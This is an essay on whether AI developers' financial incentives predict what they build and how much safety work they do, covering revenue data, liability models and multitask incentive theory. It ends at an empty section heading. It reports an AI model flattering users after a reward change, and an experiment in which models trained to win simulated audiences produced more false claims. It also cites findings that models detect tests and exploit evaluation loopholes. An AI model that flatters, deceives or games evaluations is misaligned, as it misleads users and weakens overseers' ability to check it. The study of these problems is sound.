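# Incentives in AI Development and Whether They Predict Outcomes

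## The claim that incentives predict outcomes

An incentive is a difference in what an actor gains or loses depending on what it does. Companies that build AI systems, for example, earn money, prestige and political favour for doing some things and lose them for doing others. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Critics of the industry, and some of the people who work in it, use these companies' incentives to predict which systems the companies will build, how much testing will come first, and how likely a serious accident is.

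The incentive claim is that knowing an actor's incentives is enough to predict the outcome. An outsider could then forecast what a secretive company will do without seeing inside it. If the claim is wrong, or only partly right, the outsider also needs evidence about the people in charge, the law and the technology.

### Munger's saying

The slogan for this way of reasoning is "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome". Writers usually credit it to Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's business partner and longtime vice-chairman of Berkshire Hathaway. The exact sentence is hard to trace to a dated speech or text, and its wording varies. Some people quote it with "incentives" in the plural, and others add "if" at the start. Munger discussed rewards and punishments at length in "The Psychology of Human Misjudgment", which appears in *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, a collection of his talks,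 but that discussion does not include the sentence.

Munger himself emphasized how easily people underrate incentives. In an earlier version of the talk, he put this failure first among 24 causes of human misjudgment and said he had been guilty of it all his life (Munger, 1995). Michael Lewis came close to the slogan in *The Big Short*, his book on the 2008 financial crisis, when he paraphrased Munger as saying that to predict how people would behave, "you only had to look at their incentives". The stronger claim that incentives are all you need seems to have been added in the retelling.

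Munger's favourite cases explain outcomes after the fact, though people now use them to support predictions. Federal Express could not get its night shift to move packages between aircraft fast enough, and moral appeals failed. The work got done once the company paid by the shift instead of by the hour and let everyone go home when the planes were loaded. At Xerox, a new machine sold worse than an older, inferior one because the commission scheme paid salesmen more for selling the old one. In both cases, somebody started with a puzzling outcome and traced it back to the pay scheme. Both also involve a single employer who set the pay and could change it, and an industry of competing companies has no such employer.

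Munger came nearer to prediction with Westinghouse, which lent heavily to hotel developers under accounting rules that showed high income at first and losses only later. He called this structure "almost sure" to bias a lending officer, and the company lost billions. But Munger also thought that the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who shaped the behaviour of rats and pigeons with food, had lost much of his reputation by "overclaiming for incentive superpower" and ignoring the rest of psychology. He would probably have made the same criticism of some people who use his slogan.

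### From social media to AI

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, has applied the saying to AI. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, an essay for The Economist, Harris (2024) argued that social media platforms tuned their systems to hold users for as long as possible because they sold advertising, which depends on attention. He blames this for shorter attention spans, angrier politics, and more loneliness and anxiety. He rejects the common view that it is too early to know how generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound, will affect society. He argues that the pressure to be first to market already makes it predictable that companies will rush out risky products and leave governments and the public to deal with the damage. He proposes another incentive to counter this,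 a liability regime under which companies lose real money when they cause harm.

He has since put it more starkly, describing companies that race with "the maximum incentive to cut corners on safety" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*).

On the podcast Making Sense (2026), Harris said that he repeats Munger's line in every interview, and that everything he and his colleagues had expected from social media came true. But he also conceded that they could not predict all of it, and said only that "directionally you could know the contours", which is a much smaller claim. This track record is also Harris's own assessment, made after the event, of his forecasts about one industry.

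His two cases also differ because the social media argument concerns what a product does to its users when the company sells their attention, while the AI argument concerns haste. Someone could be right that selling attention produces addictive feeds and still be wrong about how much testing a company will skip to release a model early.

In the same conversation, Harris traced ignored copyright lawsuits, teenage suicides involving chatbots, job losses and national rivalry to one cause, an arms race between developers. It is hard to say what evidence would count against an explanation this broad. His host, Sam Harris, suggested Anthropic as a possible counterexample, since it faces much the same market as its rivals but had pulled back from a Pentagon deal and declined to release a model to the general public.

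### A strong and a weak version

Two different claims travel under the slogan. On the strong version, incentives determine the outcome: given the rewards, only one result is to be expected, whoever happens to be in charge. The Reformed Broker's *Show me the incentives and I will show you the outcome*, a post on a finance blog, comes close to this, since its author reports that nothing in his industry has ever contradicted the saying. On the weak version, incentives shift the probability of an outcome. Write *O* for the outcome and *I* for the incentive. The strong version then puts P(*O* | *I*), the probability of the outcome given the incentive, at or very near 1. The weak version requires only that

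P(*O* | *I*) > P(*O* | no *I*).

This inequality holds whether an incentive raises the chance of a skipped safety test from 5% to 10% or from 5% to 90%, but a regulator would treat those two situations very differently. So although the weak version is much easier to believe, it can't guide decisions until someone estimates the size of the shift.

The main problem for the strong version of the claim is that people respond differently to the same rewards. Mastroianni's *Startling differences between humans and jukeboxes* attacks the common view that people trade behaviour for money, power or prestige, so that every social problem comes down to bad rewards. Moontower Meta's *The devil’s trick*, a commentary on his essay, accepts that incentives matter but rejects what it calls the "strong-form" reading of Munger, partly on the moral ground that if incentives settle everything, nobody is to blame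 for giving in to them. The factual objection matters more for forecasting, because if some people refuse to do wrong for money, a prediction has to take account of who holds the job.

Defenders of the strong version can explain away any counterexample by choosing the incentive after seeing the behaviour, but this makes the claim untestable. Suppose a company delays a release and loses many sales. A defender can say that it must have valued its reputation more than the sales. Had it released early, the defender would have said that it valued the sales more. Luck Lab's *Contra-freeloading* describes the same problem in the study of animals that work for food although free food is available. One can always say that an animal or a person who works without pay must be getting something else of value, but this is usually an assumption that no observation could refute. To test the incentive claim,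 the forecaster has to write down the incentive and its strength before looking at the behaviour.

### Who gains and who loses

A company is made up of groups with different stakes, and it acts among other parties with their own stakes. The table lists what each party stands to get in a simple case, where the company must decide whether to release a finished model immediately or test it for another month.

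| Actor | From releasing now | From a month of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | A lead over rivals, fame, more valuable shares | A lower risk of a scandal or an accident that ends their careers |
| Investors | Earlier revenue and a higher valuation | Some protection against lawsuits and a collapse in value |
| Staff | More valuable shares, the standing that comes with a leading model | Work that they can defend to themselves and others |
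| Customers | A better tool, sooner | Fewer faults in what they buy |
| Rivals | An opening if the release goes badly | A month in which to win the company's customers |
| Governments | National advantage, economic growth | Fewer disasters for which voters blame them |

The sums behind the middle column are very large. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, published by Axios in September, that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on scaling AI will exceed $7 trillion over the next five years. Spread evenly, that is nearly $120 billion a month. This is a forecast for the whole industry, so it does not measure what one company would lose by waiting a month. But the frontier companies have to earn a profit on the investment, and Mills infers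 that they must stay ahead of competitors. Their customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often at lower cost.

Staff and governments face conflicting pressures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people inside the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop. President Trump has written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", but Mills also counts him among those who expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful. Munger thought money was the main driver of habits, but he also named friendship and status as rewards.

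### Five steps from incentive to outcome

To get from "the company is paid to hurry" to "the company will hurry, and the public will bear the risk", an argument has to pass through five steps:

1. An incentive exists.
2. The actor perceives it.
3. The actor responds, or selection removes those who do not.
4. The responses of several actors combine.
5. Nothing offsets the result.

Suppose the company with the finished model, whose testers have asked for one more month, would lose $100 million in profit by waiting. The extra tests have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, so on average they prevent $500 million. If the company would have to pay for all of that damage, it should wait. But suppose courts and customers would make it pay only a tenth. Testing would then save the company $50 million on average and cost it $100 million, so it would gain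 by releasing now. The other nine-tenths of the damage is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Those people do not appear in the table above, and many of them have no dealings with the company. The company therefore has an incentive to skip the tests in this example, though it would lose that incentive if its share of the damage rose above a fifth.

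The executives then have to perceive the incentive, and they do not have these numbers. They can see lost sales within weeks, but a prevented accident never shows up in any report. Munger notes Skinner's finding that prompt rewards change behaviour much better than delayed ones, which tilts the decision further towards release. Executives can, however, perceive an incentive without consciously calculating it. Munger tells of a Nebraska surgeon who removed healthy gallbladders for years and who, according to a colleague, sincerely believed that the organ caused most disease. Munger calls this incentive-caused bias. In the AI company, it would look like a growing and sincere conviction that the last tests are unnecessary. An executive's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that the incentive has had no effect.

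Suppose next that the chief executive sees the lost sales clearly and decides to wait anyway. Incentives can still predict the outcome through selection, in which actors whose behaviour is rewarded survive and grow, whether or not they meant to respond to the reward. Munger credits selection with much of the success of free markets, since owners who waste money go out of business. If careful AI companies keep losing customers and investors to hasty ones, the hasty ones will eventually make up most of the industry, even if no executive changes their mind. But this takes many rounds of competition, and there are few frontier companies, some with backers who can absorb a bad month. Selection may work faster on people than on firms. Mastroianni, in a passage that Moontower Meta reproduces, argues that big rewards attract the people who care most about the rewards. Departures like Kokotajlo's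 could add to the effect by leaving behind colleagues who worry less.

The company's rivals are making the same decision. Suppose there are two companies, and whichever waits alone loses customers to the other. If both release now, neither gains by switching to a delay on its own. Their choices are then an equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Both might have preferred that they each test for a month and neither lose a sale. An equilibrium can therefore be an outcome that nobody wanted, which is why each executive's wishes are a poor guide to it. If customers punish an untested release heavily enough, both companies waiting is also an equilibrium. Researchers use formal models of races to work out which of these outcomes to expect under given payoffs.

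Last, incentives predict an outcome only if nothing offsets their effect. Munger called such offsets antidotes and gave them nearly as much attention as incentives. He praised the cash register, which stopped shop staff from stealing, and recalled that illegal price fixing was fairly common in America when the penalty was a modest fine, but fell sharply after some prominent executives went to federal prison. For the AI company, an offset could be a law that imposes the month of testing on every developer, or a large customer that refuses to buy without the results. Harris's proposal for liability assumes that such offsets can work, but they may also fail. Mills reports doubts about independent evaluators of AI models because some have close ties to the industry, and adds that the systems are so complex that auditing them in real time is extremely difficult.

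The strong version of the claim requires all five steps to hold. If each step has an 80% probability of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds about 33% of the time (0.8^5). At 95% a step, it holds about 77% of the time. The 80% and 95% figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities. A company may also skip its tests for reasons unrelated to incentives, such as overconfidence.

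Even a complete chain of incentives leads only to the release of an untested model. Whether that release harms anyone depends on what the model can do, which the incentives don't determine. On Making Sense, Harris recalled being frustrated at a conference around 2015 that people there were worried about AI, because the capabilities seemed nowhere close. He now says he was wrong, and he changed his mind because the technology had improved so fast.

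## How revenue shapes which capabilities get built

Incentives influence what researchers try to make a model do, but they can't determine which capabilities it ends up with. Economists study this influence as "directed technical change." *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) presents a simple economic model in which companies put their research money wherever they expect the most profit. Acemoglu (2014) teaches in *Directed Technological Change* that a technology is more profitable to develop when the goods produced with it sell at a high price (the price effect) and when it has a large market (the market size effect).

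The two effects can conflict. Suppose some inventions help skilled workers and others help unskilled workers. If skilled workers are scarce, what they produce is expensive, which makes inventions for them more profitable. But there are also fewer of them to use the inventions. In Acemoglu's model, the result depends on how easily one group can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let *H* and *L* be the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and *V_H* and *V_L* the profit from an invention for each group. With existing technology held fixed,

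*V_H* / *V_L* is proportional to (*H* / *L*)^((σ − 1)/σ).

If σ is 2, doubling the number of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones multiplies the relative profit from inventions for skilled workers by about 1.4, so research shifts toward the larger group. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling halves that relative profit, and research shifts toward the scarcer group.

As a rough rule, companies direct research to where price times market size is highest, whether the buyers are businesses, individuals or armed forces. But they also have to consider how much the research costs and how likely it is to work, and for AI these vary widely from one capability to another.

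### Replacing workers or assisting them

The price effect is a simple reason to expect AI companies to try to replace workers. An employer who pays someone $60,000 a year might pay nearly that much for software that does the whole job. Software that makes the same person 10% more productive might be worth $6,000 a year. With these invented figures, a company selling the second kind of software would need about ten times as many users to earn the same revenue.

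Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that companies automate more than is good for society, partly because the US taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. An employer can therefore gain by replacing a worker with a machine that is no better at the job, even though the economy produces no more than before. Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to imitate human abilities rather than extend them. He calls this a trap because workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it the means to change those incentives.

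Neither argument implies that replacement is inevitable. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites earlier work by Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell for the view that tools that assist workers tend to raise both productivity and employment, and that incentives determine how much companies develop tools that assist workers or replace them. If so, a different tax system could change how much of each they develop.

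Replacing labour isn't bad in itself. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) credits automation with raising living standards since the Industrial Revolution and with making some work less dangerous. The same invention can also replace one worker and assist another. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating a rare skill can open an occupation to people who lack it. For example, satellite navigation made London taxi drivers' memory of the streets less valuable, but it let many other people earn a living as drivers.

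Usage data have not settled whether people use AI mainly for assistance or for automation, partly because researchers classify the same behaviour differently. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analysed 3,364 patterns of interaction from Anthropic's usage data and classed 78.7% as assistance and 21.3% as automation. But the assistance figure includes "feedback loops" (32.5%), in which a person keeps correcting the AI's output. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) counts these as automation, which would raise automation's share to 54%. The trend towards automation is clearer. The Anthropic report found that the share of conversations in which users hand over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in its third edition. These figures show how customers use the product, which may differ from what its developers were paid to aim for.

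### Coding agents

Coding agents, which plan, write, test and correct software with little supervision, are the clearest case of a capability that grew along with its revenue. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public that May. By July its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). By December it had passed $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion, according to a company announcement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic's total run rate that month was $14 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*, so Claude Code accounted for about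 18% of it.

Coding's full share was probably larger, because other companies also pay Anthropic for models that write code. Cursor, a rival coding tool that uses Anthropic's models, increased its run rate tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025. Customers who paid by usage accounted for about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Reuters figures in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), but that figure covers all uses, not only coding. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, contains no newer revenue figure for Claude Code, as Amplifying's *claude code* notes.

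Anthropic's priorities shifted in the same direction as its revenue. It optimised its Claude 4 models for writing code, which The Decoder's *Anthropic triples revenue to $3 billion* identified as a key growth area in May 2025. In December it bought Bun, whose software runs JavaScript programs, to make Claude Code faster. In January 2026 it released Cowork, an agent that operates office software, and that September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot. OpenAI also built a coding agent, Codex, which Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates had a revenue run rate of $1 billion in January 2026.

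Programmers are attractive customers because some of them spend so much. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Amplifying reports that the top 5% of business users of Claude Code spent about 20 times as much as the average business user who doesn't use it. This compares the heaviest users in one group with the average in another, so it exaggerates the typical gap. It still illustrates the price effect, because although office workers are the larger market, a company has to sign up about 20 of them to earn as much as it does from one heavy user of its coding agent.

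It is harder to show that revenue caused the shift, because Anthropic built Claude Code before the product earned anything. Expected profit could still explain the shift, since Cursor's growth had already revealed the demand. This is plausible, but a forecast made in advance would make it more convincing. The consultancy Forrester made one in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, predicting that pressure from public investors would lead Anthropic to prioritise lowering Claude Code's cost over improving its capability in the near term. Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, so any savings don't seem to have reduced its capability.

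A slowdown in coding revenue would be another test of whether revenue directs research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, then grew more slowly to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. It discusses whether demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. If it is, and revenue does direct research, we should expect Anthropic to shift effort from code towards work with more unmet demand.

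### Code is also easy to check

The main rival to revenue as an explanation is that some capabilities are easier to train than others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts, so every attempt needs a score. A computer can score a program in seconds by running tests, whereas scoring a legal strategy might require an expert's opinion or a year in court. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained using automatic checks of this kind for mathematics and code. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed the general rule that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

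On this view, coding agents improved quickly because the training method suited them, and revenue followed. Both explanations fit the history of Claude Code equally well, because software is both lucrative and easy to check. Telling them apart requires looking at work that is lucrative or easy to check, but not both.

| Work | If revenue decides | If ease of checking decides |
|---|---|---|
| Software: lucrative, easy to check | Heavy investment, fast progress | Fast progress |
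| Legal advice: lucrative, hard to check | Heavy investment, including in better ways to check | Slow progress, even with investment |
| Research mathematics: little direct revenue, often checkable | Little investment | Fast progress |

Software also provides a smaller version of this test. Customers want code that other programmers can understand and maintain, but an automatic test usually checks only whether the code works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the two in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a small set of real programming tasks, but METR judged that none of the passing solutions it reviewed could go into the project unchanged. This is what we would expect if ease of checking mattered most. But METR tested one model from early 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

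OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is evidence that money also has an influence. It tests work from 44 occupations, which OpenAI picked from the industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts had to grade much of this work by hand, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen the tasks only because they were easy to check.

The best evidence would be the companies' own records of how they divided staff and computing power between kinds of work before and after a change in revenue. Outsiders don't have these records, but they could look for a change in demand that doesn't affect how hard the science is. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn did this for medicines in *Market Size in Innovation*, using the ageing of the American population. As a generation grows older, the market for some drugs expands although the drugs are no easier to discover. They found that larger markets led to many more new drugs.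 A comparable event in AI might be a law that suddenly created demand for automated tax audits. Outsiders could also look for a technical change that doesn't affect demand, such as a new program for checking legal arguments, which would make it easier to train models on them without creating new customers.

My best reading of the evidence so far is

 that both explanations are partly right: expected revenue influences where companies spend, and ease of checking influences how much progress the spending buys.

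### Mathematics and a company's own research

Few customers pay for a new theorem, yet AI companies have put serious effort into mathematics. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a system that proposes programs, scores them automatically and improves the best ones. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it improved on the best known solution in about a fifth of them. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

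Direct revenue can't explain the work on AlphaEvolve, though prestige may explain some of the spending. Automatic scoring can explain why the work succeeded. AlphaEvolve needs a program that grades each proposal, so its developers could only use it on problems that a computer can score.

Indirect revenue may explain more. Google used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres, and reported that this recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. A company might also train models on mathematics because it expects the reasoning skills to carry over to products it can sell. If so, companies should cut back this training once it stops improving anything customers pay for.

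Biology is a weaker test of whether revenue shapes which capabilities get built, because a successful drug can earn billions. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim to investors that it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude, and its hope that AI could help cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Even if such work earns little today, a profit-seeking company would have reason to fund it for what it could earn later.

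The same is true of AI that speeds up a company's own research. Anthropic has disclosed that since April 2026 its internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. It also reported that the value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Nobody pays Anthropic for this use, and it may displace sales when computing power is short. A forecast based only on current revenue would predict much less of it.

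Expected profit better explains which capabilities get built. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, and that the gains compound. thezvi reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if this approach fails. Anthropic also acknowledged that using AI to build more capable AI could pose a considerable safety risk.

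The size of the gains is uncertain. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company doesn't define a contribution or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human changes. No third party has verified the figure, and it also advertises Claude Code.

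### Approval and attention

Another worry is that companies will build consumer chatbots to do whatever pleases users at the time. Developers often train a chatbot by asking people which of two answers they prefer, fitting a second model to predict those preferences, and adjusting the chatbot to give answers that model rates highly. But people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people, and models trained on their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

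In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their ideas to an absurd degree. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that, among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

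*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, reported that users in a trial of a new version of ChatGPT were more likely to return to it daily. According to the investigation, OpenAI gave this result more weight than the doubts of staff who found the version sycophantic. It also reported that in October 2025, after OpenAI had released a safer model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

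OpenAI had an incentive to increase use, and this probably affected its decision to release the model. Advertising can't have been the direct cause, because ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026. The incentive also didn't determine how long the model stayed in use, since public ridicule and concern led OpenAI to reverse course within days.

OpenAI now sells ads, and that business is growing quickly. OpenAI announced on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, but questions whether that pace will last. OpenAI's total revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI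 в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. At that pace, annual revenue would be about $40 billion, and ads at the pre-holiday rate would make up about 5% of it.

A subscriber on a flat fee who chats for longer uses more of OpenAI's computing power without paying more, while a user who sees ads can bring in more money by chatting for longer. Harris blamed the second arrangement for the harms of social media. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Some of its plans could make that promise harder to keep. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI's interest in "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers, and Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25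 other countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing agents sponsored by businesses.

Outsiders could test whether advertising changes how ChatGPT behaves, because OpenAI shows ads only on its Free and Go plans. If ads make ChatGPT more flattering or harder to leave, the difference should appear first between those plans and the more expensive ones, when both run the same underlying model. Anthropic offers a second comparison, since it has said that Claude will stay ad-free. But Anthropic has a similar incentive, because it earns most of its revenue from usage and so gains when customers use more. Its customers can see what they are spending, however, and can switch to a competitor.

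### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win approval makes it less honest. It gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three jobs: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news. Each model wrote competing messages from a real product description, biography or article. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them.

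El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In the first, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and trained the model to produce more like it. In the second, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they had the trained and untrained models compete on material not used in training, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table shows their results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

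| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The largest increase was for Qwen on social media, where the rate of disinformation nearly tripled. Both models also produced more populist campaign rhetoric and more posts that encouraged harmful behaviour.

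The abstract of El and Zou's paper pairs results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the first comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The percentage increases also look large partly because the starting rates were low. Llama's rate of deceptive marketing, for example, rose 14.0% by going from 2.28% of sales pitches to 2.60%.

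Deception and success did not always increase together. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold barely any more, while Llama won more attention on social media with less disinformation. Some of the change in deception may therefore come from the retraining itself rather than from the models learning that deception works. The gain in persuasion seems real, at least for sales. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

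The experiment also left out much of what restrains real sellers. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it or leave a bad review, and no regulator could fine the company. El and Zou note that misleading claims like this one may be illegal under American consumer law. Their results are most relevant to markets where buyers can't easily check sellers' claims and the law is rarely enforced.

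## How a company divides effort between safety and product

Once a company has chosen which capabilities to build, it has to decide how much effort to put into making them safe. Safety effort means the staff, computing power and money that a company uses to prevent harm rather than to add capability or speed, along with any delay it accepts for that purpose. A chip that runs safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time, so the company's incentives should show up in how it splits its resources.

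### How much prevention is worth to the company

Economists who study accidents use a simple model of care. A company spends *x* on prevention, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do damage *L*. The share of harm borne, *s*, is the fraction of that damage that the company would itself pay for, whether in court or through lost business. A company that looks only at its own costs chooses *x* to minimise

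*x* + *s* · *p*(*x*) · *L*.

Suppose that *p*(*x*) = 0.1 · e^(−*x*/*k*), where *k* is $100 million and *L* is $100 billion. These numbers are invented. They mean that a company that spends nothing has a 10% chance of an accident, and that each further $100 million removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

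*x* = *k* · ln(0.1 · *s* · *L* / *k*),

or at zero if this formula gives a negative number.

| Share of harm borne | Spending on prevention | Chance of an accident | Average damage to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $461 million | 0.1% | $100 million |
| 5% | $161 million | 2% | $2 billion |
| 1% | Nothing | 10% | $10 billion |

In the top row, the company spends the amount that is best for society. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, calls this the efficient level of care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists many reasons real companies might depart from it, including damages larger than their assets, pressure from competitors and overconfidence.

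The middle row shows that the size of a safety budget can be a misleading guide to safety. A company that bears 5% of the harm still spends about a third of the efficient amount, which is enough to pay for a large and serious-looking safety team. But an accident is 20 times as likely as at the efficient level. Spending less saves the company $300 million and raises the average damage by $1.9 billion.

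The result also depends on how effective safety work is. If each step of risk reduction cost ten times as much, so that *k* was $1 billion, a company that bore all the harm would spend $2.3 billion, while one that bore 10% or less would spend nothing, because prevention would cost it more than it saved. Testing may be getting less effective. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

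Executives also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Suppose they think the chance of an accident without any safety spending is 1% when it is really 10%. With *k* back at $100 million, a company that bears all the harm would then spend $230 million, half the efficient amount, and one that bears 5% would spend nothing. Stronger liability could make a company bear more of the harm, but it wouldn't directly correct its executives' estimate of the risk.

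### Rewarding what can be measured

The model of care treats a company as a single person with a budget, but in practice managers have to get many people to divide their time between tasks, some of which they can measure much better than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

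In a simple version of their model, an employee puts *t*₁ units of effort into one task and *t*₂ into another. The tasks are equally tiring, so the employee's fatigue depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. The employer pays *b*₁ for each unit of measured effort on the first task and *b*₂ for each unit on the second. The employee will work on both only if *b*₁ = *b*₂. If *b*₁ is higher, each unit of effort earns more on the first task, so the second gets none. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, *b*₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for the first task draws all the effort away from the second.

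An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do better to pay a flat salary, if employees will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The result is less extreme if people tire of doing only one thing, since they then keep doing some of the second task. But strong rewards for the measurable task still shift effort towards it.

An AI company can easily measure a launch by its date, users, revenue and benchmark scores, but the prevention of a rare disaster is very hard to measure. If a safety team cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one rises from about 90% to about 95%. A decade without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the team reduced the risk, and a manager could not fairly base promotions on it.

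Managers can reward measurable substitutes for safety, such as the number of tests run or faults found. This brings some effort back to safety, but within the safety team it shifts effort toward whatever is counted. Someone paid for each fault found has a reason to look for many small ones rather than spend a year looking for a serious one that may not exist.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs, so that bonuses for one don't draw effort from the other. This is an argument for a separate safety team with its own goals. Separation protects the team's time, but the team also needs computing power, and its access to that isn't protected because the executives who allocate it usually have launches to deliver as well.

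### Safety work that also sells the product

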